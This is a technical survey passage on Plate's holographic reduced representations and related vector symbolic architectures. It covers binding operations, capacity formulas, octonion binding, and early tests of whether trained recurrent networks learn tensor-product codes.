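To unbind y from x ⊛ y, Plate reverses the order of all the entries of x except the first and convolves the result, written x*, with x ⊛ y. For suitable vectors, x* is an approximate inverse of x. The vectors x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (0, 1, 2) are not suitable. Here x ⊛ y is (7, 7, 4) and x* is (1, 3, 2), and convolving them gives (33, 36, 39). The entries rise in equal steps, like those of y, but a large constant added to each one obscures the pattern. This happens because all the entries of x are positive. Plate's analysis assumes that the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/n, which gives the vectors a length of about 1. The first entry of x ⊛ x* is then close to 1 and the others are close to 0. Convolving y with (1, 0, ..., 0) would leave it unchanged, so convolving it with x ⊛ x* produces a distorted copy of y.

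An exact inverse usually exists as well. For (1, 2, 3) it is (−5/18, 7/18, 1/18), and convolving this with (7, 7, 4) gives exactly (0, 1, 2). Both inverses reverse the phases of x, but the approximate inverse has the same amplitudes as x, while the exact inverse has their reciprocals. A random vector with 1,000 entries has typical amplitudes of around 1, but the amplitude at its weakest frequency is only about 0.04, so the exact inverse multiplies the component at that frequency by about 25. This restores y if the code contains only x ⊛ y, but it also magnifies any other pairs in the code, which is why Plate generally preferred the approximate inverse.

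The two inverses are identical if x has an amplitude of 1 at every frequency. Plate calls such vectors unitary. They are useful when a system must bind and unbind with the same vector many times. He gives the example of a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items at one end. Each addition binds the existing contents to a vector p, and each removal unbinds them. Each cycle distorts the contents a little more unless p is unitary.

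Even with unitary vectors, the other pairs in the code add noise to the result. Plate therefore used a clean-up memory, which stores every vector the system might need to produce. It compares the noisy vector with all of them and returns the one with the largest dot product. In his simulations, the memory was a list of vectors searched for the best match. The code only has to contain enough information to pick out the right entry on the list. Plate calculated that three pairs chosen from 1,024 items amount to slightly less than 60 bits, and judged that 512 numbers could comfortably store them. The original six vectors contain 3,072 numbers, which no method could recover from 512 without such a list.

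### A clause as a filler

Plate's main example is "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". He first encodes the clause and then uses it as a filler in the sentence:

clause = eat + agent_eat ⊛ Mark + object_eat ⊛ fish

sentence = cause + agent_cause ⊛ hunger + object_cause ⊛ clause

Every vector in these formulas has 512 entries, including those for the clause and the sentence. Plate divides each sum by √3 to keep its length close to 1. The verb appears as an extra vector that identifies the kind of event. Each verb has its own agent and object roles, but the agent roles for eating and seeing are similar vectors because each is the sum of a general "agent" vector and a random one. Plate builds the vectors for people in the same way. Mark's vector is the sum of "being", "person" and a random vector unique to Mark.

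To find out what hunger caused, one convolves the sentence with the approximate inverse of object_cause. The third term becomes a distorted copy of the clause, and the other two become noise. Clean-up then replaces the result with the stored vector for the clause. Convolving this with the approximate inverse of agent_eat gives a noisy version of Mark, which a second clean-up identifies. One can also skip the first clean-up and unbind both roles in one step. Plate's simulation produced these dot products:

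| Vector to recover | Best match | Next two matches |
|---|---|---|
| Object of "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" | "Mark ate the fish" 0.63 | "John ate" 0.46, eat 0.43 |
| Agent of "Mark ate the fish" | Mark 0.62 | John 0.47, Paul 0.41 |
| Agent of the clause, without the first clean-up | Mark 0.27 | Paul 0.23, Luke 0.22 |
| Object of the clause, without the first clean-up | the fish 0.39 | fish 0.24, food 0.23 |
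| Object of "John ate", which has none | food 0.07 | the bread 0.06, object_see 0.06 |

Every filler that was present scored highest, though Mark did so only by a narrow margin on the direct route. The scores are well below 1 largely because of the division by √3, which reduces the expected score for Mark in the second row to 0.58. John and Paul score highly because they share two of Mark's three components. The table comes from a single set of random vectors, so it illustrates the method but does not measure how often it fails.

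The more accurate route works only if the clean-up memory already contains "Mark ate the fish" as a whole. A system that encounters a new clause must either add it to the memory or take the less reliable direct route. In 1991 Plate had already simulated a machine that read out long sequences by dividing them into shorter ones and storing each as a new item. It worked with 1,024-entry vectors, although he later wrote that he controlled the order of its steps by hand.

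One can also compare two HRRs without unpacking either, which is the property Hinton wanted from a reduced description. The vector for "John saw the fish" has a dot product of 0.71 with "John saw Mark", which keeps John as the agent, but only 0.33 with "The fish saw John", which has the same words but swaps the nouns' roles. But similarity does not carry over from one level of nesting to another. "Mark ate the fish" has a dot product of only 0.02 with "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", because binding the clause to a role produces a vector unlike the clause. To make the two similar, Plate suggests adding some of the unbound filler to the code.

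### The size of the noise

The number of pairs that fit into one vector depends on how often noise makes a wrong candidate match better than the right one. If random vectors have n entries, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n, the dot product of two unrelated vectors is a sum of n products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/n². The variance of the dot product is therefore n × 1/n² = 1/n.

Unbinding one pair from a sum of k bound pairs gives the right filler plus k − 1 unwanted terms, each of which behaves like another random vector of length about 1. A wrong candidate is unrelated to all k vectors, and each adds a variance of 1/n to its score, for a total of k/n. The scores of wrong candidates are therefore spread around 0 with a standard deviation of about √(k/n), which is 0.1 for k = 10 and n = 1,000. The right candidate has a dot product of about 1 with itself, so its score lies near 1.

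Plate's own analysis also includes the distortion from the approximate inverse. It gives the score a variance of (2n + 2)/n² + (k − 1)/n for a wrong candidate and (6n + 4)/n² + (k − 1)/n for the right one. With ten pairs and 1,000 entries, the standard deviations are 0.105 and 0.122, close to the simple estimate. If the clean-up memory contains 1,000 wrong candidates, the chance that any of them scores above 0.5 is about one in a thousand. In the simulation, the highest score for "John ate", which has no object, was 0.07, consistent with the predicted standard deviation of 1/√512, or 0.044.

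The recovered vector is nevertheless mostly noise. With ten pairs, the error is about √10 times as long as the filler. In a tensor product with thirteen bindings and random 100-entry roles, the error is only about a third as long as the filler. Clean-up succeeds because the error is spread over 1,000 dimensions and so has little similarity to any particular wrong candidate.

Similar fillers are harder to tell apart. In "Mark ate the fish", only Mark's individual component separates him from other people, which reduces the expected gap between the right and wrong scores from 0.58 to 0.19. Plate calculated that a random set of 512-entry vectors would still identify Mark correctly with a probability of at least 0.996 with three other people in the memory. With a hundred others, this fell to 0.984.

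For unrelated vectors, Plate derived a lower limit on the number of pairs that a code can hold:

k > n / (16 ln(m²/q)) − 2

Here m is the number of vectors in the clean-up memory, and q is the probability of at least one error when a system looks for the stored pairs by testing every possible combination of two vectors. For ten pairs, 1,000 candidates and a 1% chance of error, the formula guarantees success with about 3,500 entries. This is a cautious figure. Plate also solved the underlying equation numerically and found that the required length was close to

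n = 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / (30q⁴))

The same task then requires only about 1,060 entries, and later capacity theory gave an even lower estimate of the crosstalk. The required length grows in proportion to the number of pairs but only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Increasing the vocabulary from a thousand to a million items would raise the required length by about a third.

For a nested structure, Plate counts the terms that remain after multiplying out all the brackets. "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" has five. Deeper terms are slightly noisier, unless the roles are unitary, but the number of terms matters more. A fixed length therefore does not always save space. A full binary tree with 32 symbols at the lowest level would need about 3,200 entries by Plate's second formula, which he fitted to codes with up to 14 pairs. A tensor product with two-entry roles and 100-entry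 symbols uses the same number of entries and recovers the symbols exactly. An HRR does better with sparse trees, because empty positions add no noise and take up no space. Plate recommended HRRs for "small cohesive chunks" and thought other kinds of memory better for long lists.

### Order and exact recovery

Like any code of fixed length, an HRR cannot return several arbitrary fillers exactly. A tensor product with linearly independent roles can return a filler that the system has never stored, while an HRR in practice needs a clean-up memory that already contains it. HRRs are also limited to random vectors, but sensory signals rarely look like independent random numbers, and many networks of the time used individual units for meaningful features. Plate's solution was to give each feature its own random vector, as with "person", and to use a separate matrix memory to translate vectors that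 came from elsewhere.

Circular convolution also loses the difference between role and filler, because x ⊛ y always equals y ⊛ x. In an outer product, one vector determines the rows and the other the columns, so swapping them usually changes the result. Plate noticed this problem with convolution in a scheme for reasoning about probabilities, which binds evidence to a hypothesis. The probability of a fever given flu has the same code as the probability of flu given a fever.

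In nested structures, the order of the roles is lost as well. Suppose a tree has the pair (a, b) on its left branch and (c, d) on its right. The symbol b has the role left ⊛ right, and c has the role right ⊛ left, which is the same vector. The tree therefore has the same code as one with (a, c) on the left and (b, d) on the right, and no clean-up memory can separate them. Verb-specific roles prevent most such confusions in sentences, because agent_eat and agent_cause are different vectors. The problem returns when a causal statement has other causal statements as both its agent and its object. Plate wrote that it remained to be seen whether this would matter in practice.

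He also offered a remedy: shuffle the entries of the two vectors in different fixed ways before convolving them. Binding then depends on the order of the vectors, but with three or more it also depends on how they are grouped. Shuffling, or random permutation, can also replace convolution. Recchia and colleagues (2015) compared the two and found that random permutations could reliably store more pairs in a single memory.

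## The wider family of vector symbolic schemes and its limits, 1994-2022

Plate's convolution is one of several ways to bind two vectors without making the result longer. From the 1990s onwards, other researchers proposed schemes with different operations, some as simple as comparing bits. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, compare twelve schemes, including tensor products and Plate's holographic reduced representations (HRRs). They attribute the variety to independent groups that started from different assumptions and mathematics, and do not think this history offers a way to pick the best scheme.

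Most of the schemes represent symbols by long random vectors. An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular vectors, but the number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with n. A scheme can therefore have far more symbols than its vectors have entries, although the slight overlap between vectors causes a little crosstalk.

### Binding bits

Pentti Kanerva developed binary spatter codes in the mid-1990s. These codes represent roles and fillers as vectors of random zeros and ones and bind them by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, binding the role 10110010 to the filler 01100110 gives 11010100. Applying XOR with the role again gives back 01100110, because flipping a bit twice restores it. Binding and unbinding are therefore the same operation, and unbinding a single pair recovers the filler exactly.

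Superposition is a majority vote at each position. If the code also contains the pairs 10011001 and 01110010, the vote gives 11010000. XOR with the role then gives 01100010, which matches the filler in seven of its eight bits. With three random pairs, a recovered bit is wrong only if the bits from both other pairs differ from the correct one, which happens a quarter of the time. In a vector of 10,000 bits, the recovered filler therefore has about 7,500 correct bits, while an unrelated vector would match in about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a clean-up memory can easily tell the two apart. For an even number of pairs, designers often add a fixed random vector to break ties.

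Ross Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme (1998) usually uses vectors with entries of 1 and −1. It binds two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and superposes vectors by adding them. XOR in a spatter code becomes the same multiplication if each 0 is rewritten as 1 and each 1 as −1. Gayler's scheme keeps the sum at each position, while the spatter code keeps only the majority value. Three pairs with entries 1, 1 and 1 add up to 3, and three with 1, 1 and −1 add up to 1, but the majority is the same for both. Taking the majority in stages can also change the result. If three pairs in a spatter code have a 1 at some position and two have a 0, the majority of all five is 1. If the first three are combined first and their result is then combined with the other two, the majority is 0.

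### Angles, matrices and sparse codes

Plate also developed a version of HRRs in which each entry is an angle, represented by a complex number of length 1. Binding adds the angles, so 350° and 30° give 20°, and unbinding subtracts them. Convolution does the same to the phases of unitary vectors, but this version needs no Fourier transforms. Superposition adds the complex numbers like arrows and may then reset each sum's length to 1. Spatter codes are the special case in which the only angles are 0° and 180°. A full range of angles can also encode quantities. For example, multiplying every angle in a vector by 2.5 gives a code for 2.5 that resembles the codes for nearby numbers.

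In the scheme that Gallant and Okaywe proposed in 2013, each role is a random matrix, and binding multiplies the filler by it. A matrix with the rows [0, 1] and [−1, 0] turns the vector for "cats", [1, 2], into [2, −1], and the inverse matrix turns it back. The drawback is that a role for fillers with 1,000 entries takes a million numbers. A role is also a matrix rather than a vector, so it cannot directly serve as a filler.

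| Scheme | Entries | Binding | Unbinding | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor products | Real numbers | Outer product | Multiplication by an unbinding vector | Addition |
| HRRs | Real numbers | Circular convolution | Convolution with the approximate inverse | Addition |
| Complex-phase HRRs | Angles | Adding angles | Subtracting angles | Adding arrows, often with lengths reset to 1 |
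| Binary spatter codes | 0 and 1 | XOR | XOR | Majority vote |
| Multiply-add-permute | Usually 1 and −1 | Entry-by-entry multiplication | Entry-by-entry multiplication | Addition, sometimes keeping only signs |
| Matrix binding | Usually 1 and −1 | Multiplication by the role's matrix | Multiplication by the inverse matrix | Addition |

Some schemes use sparse vectors, in which perhaps one entry in a hundred is 1 and the rest are 0. Rachkovskij and Kussul combined such vectors by putting a 1 wherever any of them has one, then keeping only the 1s that coincide with a 1 in a shuffled copy of the result. The remaining 1s depend on all the inputs together, so the final vector encodes the combination. Unlike the products in the table, this vector is also similar to each input, so a system can find the inputs by searching its memory for similar vectors, without unbinding.

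### Order and nesting

XOR and entry-by-entry multiplication ignore the order of their inputs, as convolution does. A worse problem is that each operation is its own inverse, so using the same role twice cancels it. In a tree, a symbol a on the left branch of the left branch would have the code left XOR left XOR a, which equals a.

Gayler therefore made permutation, a fixed shuffling of the entries, essential to his scheme. The simplest permutation moves every entry one place to the right and the last entry to the front. This turns the pair 11010100 into 01101010, and XOR with the role 10110010 then gives 11011000, which no longer equals the filler. To recover the filler, one applies XOR with the role, shifts the bits back to the left and applies XOR again with the same role. Shuffling only one of two inputs also makes their order matter, much as in Plate's remedy for convolution.

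Permutation can also replace role vectors. If P is the permutation, the code for "cats chase dogs" can be P(P(cats)) + P(chase) + dogs, where the number of shuffles marks the position. To add another word, one shuffles the whole sum once and adds the word's vector. The shuffling itself loses no information, because every permutation has an exact inverse. But the third position is as unlike the fourth as the tenth, so the code loses the similarity between neighbouring roles that Smolensky had valued. Kleyko and colleagues describe partial permutations, which shuffle only some of the entries, as a way to keep some of this similarity.

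### Gayler's reply to Jackendoff

Gayler named the family in 2003 in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had set out four things that a theory of the brain must explain about language, and held that typical neural networks could explain none of them. Gayler replied that vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) could explain them. Kanerva introduced another name for the field, hyperdimensional computing, in 2009.

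One of Jackendoff's challenges was the number of bindings in language. His example was "The little star's beside a big star", and Gayler counted about 130 elements and 160 relations in Jackendoff's analysis of its sound, grammar and meaning. The listener must assemble this structure, which may be new, in the time it takes to hear the sentence. A VSA can do this without training, since multiplication works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar vectors. But Gayler admitted that the existing systems could only fill in a fixed template. None could yet decide from the incoming words which structure to build, so his answer explained how a network might store a sentence's bindings but not how it would find them.

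The same sentence contains two stars, and adding the vector for "star" to itself gives only a longer vector for "star". Binding each star to its size distinguishes them, but the same method fails for a little star and a red star, because little × star + red × star equals (little + red) × star, which could equally describe one little red star. Gayler solved this by binding the whole description of each object to an identity vector, which he computed by permuting the description. This needs no arbitrary labels, and two objects with identical descriptions remain indistinguishable, which he thought reasonable. However, multiplying a description with k properties by its own permutation produces k² terms, so ten properties produce a hundred terms that interfere with one another.

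Jackendoff also asked how a network could represent variables, which rules of grammar require. Smolensky had already demonstrated one way, binding a variable to its value. Gayler added another, in which multiplying by the product x × b replaces x with b. For example, x × y becomes b × y, because x × x is a vector of ones. The multiplication replaces x in every term of a sum at once, but it turns any term without x into noise.

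The remaining challenge was that language seems to need the same structures in working memory and long-term memory. Networks typically hold the contents of working memory as vectors of activity and long-term memories as matrices of connection strengths. Gayler considered the difference between vectors and matrices more important than the difference between activity and connections. A VSA encodes even a complex structure as a vector, so both memories could in principle use the same code.

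The best-known brain model to use such binding is Spaun, the Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network, which Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues built from simulated spiking neurons. Its "semantic pointers" are HRRs, and it binds them by circular convolution. According to Kleyko and colleagues, Gosmann and Eliasmith later proposed another operation, meant to suit spiking neurons better, that recovered sequences more accurately than convolution. Spaun shows that neuron-like units can bind this way, but it is not evidence that brains do, because its designers built the convolution in.

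### One formula for the family

Gayler observed that all these schemes bind by applying a function to the n² entries of the outer product. For the main operations this function is linear, so each entry of the result is a weighted sum of those n² entries. Convolution, which Plate's scheme uses, sums the wrapped diagonals of the outer product. Entry-by-entry multiplication keeps only the main diagonal, so (1, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 2) give (0, 2, 6).

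The outer product of these two vectors can be written row by row as a list of nine numbers. Each operation then multiplies this list by a matrix with three rows and nine columns. For entry-by-entry multiplication, the rows pick out the first, fifth and ninth numbers. For convolution, the first row adds the first, sixth and eighth numbers, the second row adds the second, fourth and ninth, and the third row adds the third, fifth and seventh.

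The same holds for any binding operation B that is bilinear, or linear in each of its two inputs. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. A filler f is the sum of fᵢ eᵢ, and a role r is the sum of rⱼ eⱼ, so

B(f, r) = Σᵢⱼ fᵢ rⱼ B(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The numbers fᵢ rⱼ are the entries of the outer product. If W is the matrix whose columns are the vectors B(eᵢ, eⱼ), then B(f, r) is W times the outer product written as a list. Since W is the same for every pair, adding the bound pairs is the same as adding the outer products and applying W once. The finished code is therefore Wx, a linear transformation with no constant term, where x is the tensor product representation (TPR) of the structure written as a list. In a nested structure, the same argument applies to products of three or more vectors, and W then acts on the arrays for all depths together.

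Adding angles amounts to multiplying complex numbers, which is a bilinear operation. If one arrow has horizontal and vertical parts a₁ and a₂, and another has b₁ and b₂, their product has parts a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ and a₁b₂ + a₂b₁, which are sums and differences of entries of an outer product. Matrix binding also fits if each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The columns of the TPR are then the separate fillers, and W consists of the role matrices placed side by side. The same construction covers positions marked by permutation, because every permutation can be written as a matrix.

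*Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025), which describes a version of the programming language Lisp built on a VSA, defines a VSA as a vector space with a bilinear product and an approximate inverse. It notes that some schemes, including Kanerva's, meet this definition only loosely. Kanerva's XOR is bilinear when the bits are written as 1 and −1, but his majority vote is not linear, because it turns a sum of 5 and a sum of 1 into the same entry. For three random pairs, the best linear approximation to the vote accounts for 75% of its variance, and this share falls toward 2/π, or about 64%, as the number of pairs grows.

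Normalisation, which rescales a code to a standard length, is also nonlinear, because it gives the same code to a structure's TPR and to twice that TPR. It distorts the code less than voting does, since it leaves the proportions of the entries unchanged. Plate's division by √3 is linear as long as every structure has three terms. Gayler's identity vectors are also nonlinear, because they multiply a description by itself.

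The formula is also general enough to fit codes with no shared parts. If every filler and every role has its own one-hot vector, W has a separate column for each pair and can assign the pairs any vectors, including those of atomic pair coding. The formula becomes a real restriction only when the filler and role vectors are short enough that pairs have to share columns, or when one tests it on pairs not used to choose W.

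### How many pairs fit

Plate had calculated a safe length for HRRs with a given number of pairs. In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) derived the actual accuracy for several schemes at once. They considered a simple recurrent network that stores a sequence of symbols by multiplying its state at each step by a fixed length-preserving matrix and adding the random vector for the next symbol. This is the method of marking positions by shuffling if the matrix is a permutation, and a form of HRR if the matrix carries out convolution with a fixed unitary vector.

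To find out which symbol came K steps ago, one undoes K of the multiplications and takes the dot product of the result with each of the D symbol vectors. On a suitable scale, the right symbol scores about 1 and the wrong ones about 0. With N entries and M stored symbols, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about √(M/N), as in the simple estimate for HRRs. The right symbol therefore leads by s = √(N/M) standard deviations. The readout is correct if the right score exceeds all D − 1 wrong ones, which has the probability

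p = ∫ φ(h) [Φ(h + s)]^(D−1) dh

φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(h + s) is the probability that a single wrong score is below the correct score when the noise in the correct score equals h. The formula averages over all values of h.

For 1,000 entries and 27 symbols (the alphabet and a space), it gives an accuracy of about 99% with 50 stored letters, 85% with 100 and 59% with 200, compared with 4% for guessing. Doubling both the entries and the stored letters does not change the accuracy, because only their ratio matters.

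When M is large, the calculation does not depend on how the vectors' entries are distributed. In simulations, the same curve fitted vectors of 1 and −1 with permutation, HRRs, complex-phase vectors and random matrices, so the choice between these schemes hardly matters for this task. Frady and colleagues counted each complex entry as two numbers because it takes two to store.

When errors are rare, the formula simplifies to

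N ≈ 4M ln((D − 1) / 2ε)

where ε is the chance of error for each symbol. Ten pairs, a thousand candidates and a 1% chance of any error require about 525 entries, roughly half of what Plate's fitted formula gives. Plate's task was harder, however, because his system had to test every combination of two vectors, whereas here the position is known.

Capacity can also be measured in bits per entry. Plate's analysis had implied at least 0.16 bits. Frady and colleagues found nearly 0.4 for 27 symbols and more than 0.5 for very large sets of symbols. But the maximum for 27 symbols occurs at about 160 letters per 1,000 entries, where their formula gives an error rate of roughly a third. When nearly every letter must be retrieved correctly, capacity is lower, and their best approximation gives 0.27 bits.

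Rounding reduces capacity. If a code with many pairs keeps only the sign of each sum, as a majority vote does, the right symbol's lead over the others shrinks to √(2/π), or about 80%, of its former value. A code of 10,000 bits then holds about as many pairs as one of 6,400 unrounded sums, though each bit takes less space than a sum.

A better readout can increase the capacity without changing the code. The usual readout takes dot products with the symbol vectors themselves, so it has crosstalk, like Smolensky's self-addressing. Frady and colleagues also tested the linear readout that minimizes average error, which accounts for how the stored vectors overlap. It helps most when M × D is no larger than about N, because the vectors for all combinations of symbol and position can then be linearly independent. In that case it works like exact unbinding vectors, but finding it requires inverting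 an N × N matrix. For continuous values, the capacity can reach many bits per entry and depends mainly on noise in the units.

All these figures assume that the network starts empty and that the sequence ends. In an endless stream, crosstalk would eventually make every stored letter unrecoverable, so the network must forget. If it multiplies its old state by 0.99 at each step, a network with 10,000 units can recall the letter from 100 steps ago almost without error, but the letter from 200 steps ago only about half the time. When the symbol vectors consist of 1s and −1s, limiting each unit's activity to between −12 and 12 makes the network forget at about the same rate.

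Kleyko and colleagues report higher figures for later decoding methods, 1.2 bits per entry in one study and 1.4 in another. Both studies used procedures more elaborate than a single search for the nearest match. Kleyko and colleagues also cite bounds by Thomas and others that guarantee perfect recovery of sets and sequences of limited size. Such a guarantee requires longer vectors than a formula for average accuracy does.

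### The best binding operation

Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, searched for the best binding operation among linear transforms of the outer product, for vectors whose entries are drawn independently from a normal distribution. They called such operations quadratic because each entry of the result is a sum of products of two numbers. They required unbinding to take the same form, with the role and the code as its inputs. They measured the average squared error of the recovered filler before any clean-up, scaled so that an all-zero answer has an error of 1.

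For a single pair and a code as long as the filler, HRRs have an error of 1/2. A numerical search from ten random starting points reached 1/5 every time. Behind the apparently random weights it found, Hiratani and Sompolinsky discovered blocks of eight by eight numbers, which turned out to be the multiplication rule of the octonions, a number system with eight components. One can build the same operation directly by cutting both vectors into blocks of eight and multiplying the blocks as octonions. With blocks of K entries, the error is 2/(K + 2):

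| Block size K | Multiplication | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry by entry | 2/3 |
| 2 | Complex numbers | 1/2 |
| 4 | Quaternions | 1/3 |
| 8 | Octonions | 1/5 |

Unbinding returns each block of the filler multiplied by the squared length of the matching block of the role, up to a constant. In random vectors, this length varies less from block to block when the blocks are larger, so the filler is recovered with less distortion. The improvement stops at blocks of size eight, because the equations that the multiplication rule must satisfy have solutions only for sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8. Hiratani and Sompolinsky proved that octonion binding meets the conditions for an optimum, and in their simulations it was stable under small random changes, but they did not rule out a better binding.

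The result for one pair depends heavily on the assumptions. If all entries are 1 or −1, every block has the same length, and even entry-by-entry multiplication recovers a single filler exactly. Addition also recovers it exactly, for any vectors, because one can subtract the role from the sum. But addition is useless for more than one pair, and binding is mainly needed when there are several.

For many pairs, Hiratani and Sompolinsky proved a limit on all quadratic operations that return the filler at its original strength on average. If the fillers have N entries, the code has N_c entries and there are L pairs, the error is at least

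L × N / N_c

plus a term that does not grow with L. The proof assumes that the code makes use of all its dimensions. When the code is as long as the fillers, the error is L − 3/4 for octonion binding and about L for HRRs. For ten pairs that means 9.25 against 10, so the noise far outweighs the filler in both cases, and only a longer code or a clean-up memory can help. Without clean-up, reducing the error to about 0.1 for ten pairs of 1,000-entry vectors takes a code of roughly 100,000 entries.

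This limit is consistent with Smolensky's proof of exact recovery for tensor products. His unbinding vectors depend on the whole set of roles, while Hiratani and Sompolinsky allow the unbinding operation to use only the role in question, and average over random roles. Their limit therefore applies to a system that must handle new roles. A system with a small, fixed set of roles can do better by adjusting its readout to them.

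With a clean-up memory of 5,000 items, octonion binding made fewer mistakes than HRRs when the code held five or ten pairs. The difference disappeared at 20 pairs, with vectors lengthened in proportion to the number of pairs. Hiratani and Sompolinsky consider the smaller numbers more relevant to human working memory, which holds fewer than ten items by the estimates they cite.

They also tested a binding operation with random weights, which performed about as well as HRRs. When there are many pairs and the code is much shorter than the full tensor product, no quadratic operation covered by their proof can do significantly better. There is therefore little reason to expect a network that learned to bind to arrive at convolution or any other tidy operation in particular.

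## First tests on trained recurrent networks and sentence encoders, 2012-2020

Tensor product representations and vector symbolic architectures bind roles to fillers with an operation chosen by their designers. By the 2010s, engineers were training recurrent networks to translate whole sentences without specifying roles, fillers or a rule for combining them. To learn whether training alone had produced role-filler codes, researchers needed a way to find them in vectors whose individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

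### A network that learned to multiply

An early test was Monner and Reggia's *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (submitted in 2012, published in 2013). Frank and colleagues had claimed in 2009 that their network behaved systematically without containing a symbol system. Monner and Reggia suspected that such networks do contain one, but that it exists only in the learned patterns of activity and can't be seen in the wiring.

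Their own network first received a scene with two to four objects, each with a size, a colour, a shape and a label such as L1, and relations between them such as "on". It then received a sentence about the scene, such as "the small pyramids are on the blue block", as an unbroken stream of speech sounds. Finally, it had to answer prompts, such as one for the labels of the small pyramids. The labels never occurred in the sentence, so the network had to match the words to its memory of the scene. It trained on five million scenes and sentences, at most about 0.005% of the possible ones. On average over 20 training runs, it then answered every prompt correctly in 95 out of 100 new trials.

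The network was a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network whose units have gates. A gate multiplies the signal that enters, leaves or stays in a unit by a number that the network computes. Across a layer, the gates multiply two vectors entry by entry, and the units can add the result to what they already hold. Gayler's multiply-add-permute scheme uses these same two operations for binding and superposition. To see which gates mattered, Monner and Reggia removed gates and connections until further removal caused a sharp drop in accuracy. The remaining network was about a third of the original size and performed equally well.

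In this reduced network, one can trace how the code for a scene develops. If L1 is small, the input "small" produces one learned vector on the gates and L1 produces another on the units, and the layer adds their product to its memory. The network builds a second vector for the sentence and multiplies it by the scene vector. It then multiplies the result by a vector produced by a prompt such as "small pyramid". The output weights act as a clean-up memory by comparing this product with a learned vector for each possible answer.

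Gayler's scheme would use the same vector for "small" in prompts and in the clean-up memory. In the network, the two vectors for a concept were each other's best match in only 10 of 38 comparisons, so it did not follow this scheme. Monner and Reggia therefore proposed a looser version, in which each vector may also contain a factor shared by all concepts of the same kind. These factors cancel out in certain products. For example, the prompt vector for "cylinder" times the clean-up vector for L3 should resemble the network's code for a cylinder labelled L3. They tested 36 combinations of features and labels this way and found the predicted best match in 212 of 216 comparisons for the reduced network and 169 of 216 for the original. Random guessing would produce about six matches.

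This result is partly due to the network's wiring. Its gates multiply by construction, so the binding operation was available before training began, and Monner and Reggia acknowledge that the form of the code follows largely from the structure of the reduced network. Training supplied the vectors and a way to decode their products. They also formed the successful hypothesis after the stricter hypothesis had failed. The network did not learn to use word order, because its task rarely required it. After "the red pyramid is on the blue block", its code could also contain an unwanted term for a red cylinder elsewhere in the scene.

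### Fitting a tensor product to a trained network

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a method that does not require any particular wiring. Smolensky was one of the four authors. They treated the tensor product representation as a hypothesis about the vectors inside a trained network and tested it in four steps:

1. Train a network with an encoder and a decoder, freeze its weights and record the vector E that the encoder produces for each input. This is the target network.
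2. Choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about the roles the target network uses. The scheme turns every input into a set of filler-role pairs.
3. Train a tensor product encoder to reproduce the recorded vectors. It has an adjustable vector for each filler and each role, adds up their outer products, writes the sum as a list x and computes Wx + b. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimise the squared difference between Wx + b and E.
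4. Give Wx + b to the target network's decoder in place of E, with no further training, and count how often the output is correct. This is the substitution accuracy.

The last step is necessary because the squared error alone is hard to interpret. A small error may be in numbers that don't affect the decoder's output or in numbers that do. The decoder also plays no part in training the tensor product encoder, so the encoder cannot adapt to it. If the substitution accuracy is high, a single formula can replace an encoder that read its input one item at a time.

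McCoy and colleagues compared six role schemes, shown here for the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6:

| Role scheme | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth-last | third-last | second-last | last |
| Bidirectional | first and fourth-last | second and third-last | third and second-last | fourth and last |
| Neighbours | between start and 1 | between 3 and 1 | between 1 and 6 | between 1 and end |
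| Tree position | left | right, left, left | right, left, right | right, right |
| Bag of words | same role | same role | same role | same role |

A bidirectional role amounts to a position plus the length of the sequence. Sequences of up to six digits have six left-to-right roles but 21 bidirectional ones. A fixed rule determines the tree positions by repeatedly joining the smallest digit, excluding the last one in the sequence, to its right-hand neighbour. With bag-of-words roles, the code records which digits occur and how often, but not their order.

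The bidirectional scheme includes the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes as special cases. It can reproduce either one exactly by using the same vector for all roles that share a position in that scheme, so it should never fit much worse than either. A high score for bidirectional roles is therefore informative mainly when the simpler schemes score much lower.

### Tasks, decoders and roles

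The first target networks encoded one to six random digits as a vector of 60 numbers. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM. McCoy and colleagues trained five copies of each network on 40,000 sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. When both the encoder and the decoder worked in one direction, the networks learned all four tasks almost perfectly. The average substitution accuracies, in percent, were:

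| Task | Output for 3, 1, 1, 6 | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3, 1, 1, 6 | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Reversing | 6, 1, 1, 3 | 6.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 0.2 |
| Interleaving | 3, 6, 1, 1 | 26.9 | 18.1 | 99.2 | 62.8 | 35.7 | 0.3 |
| Sorting | 1, 1, 3, 6 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

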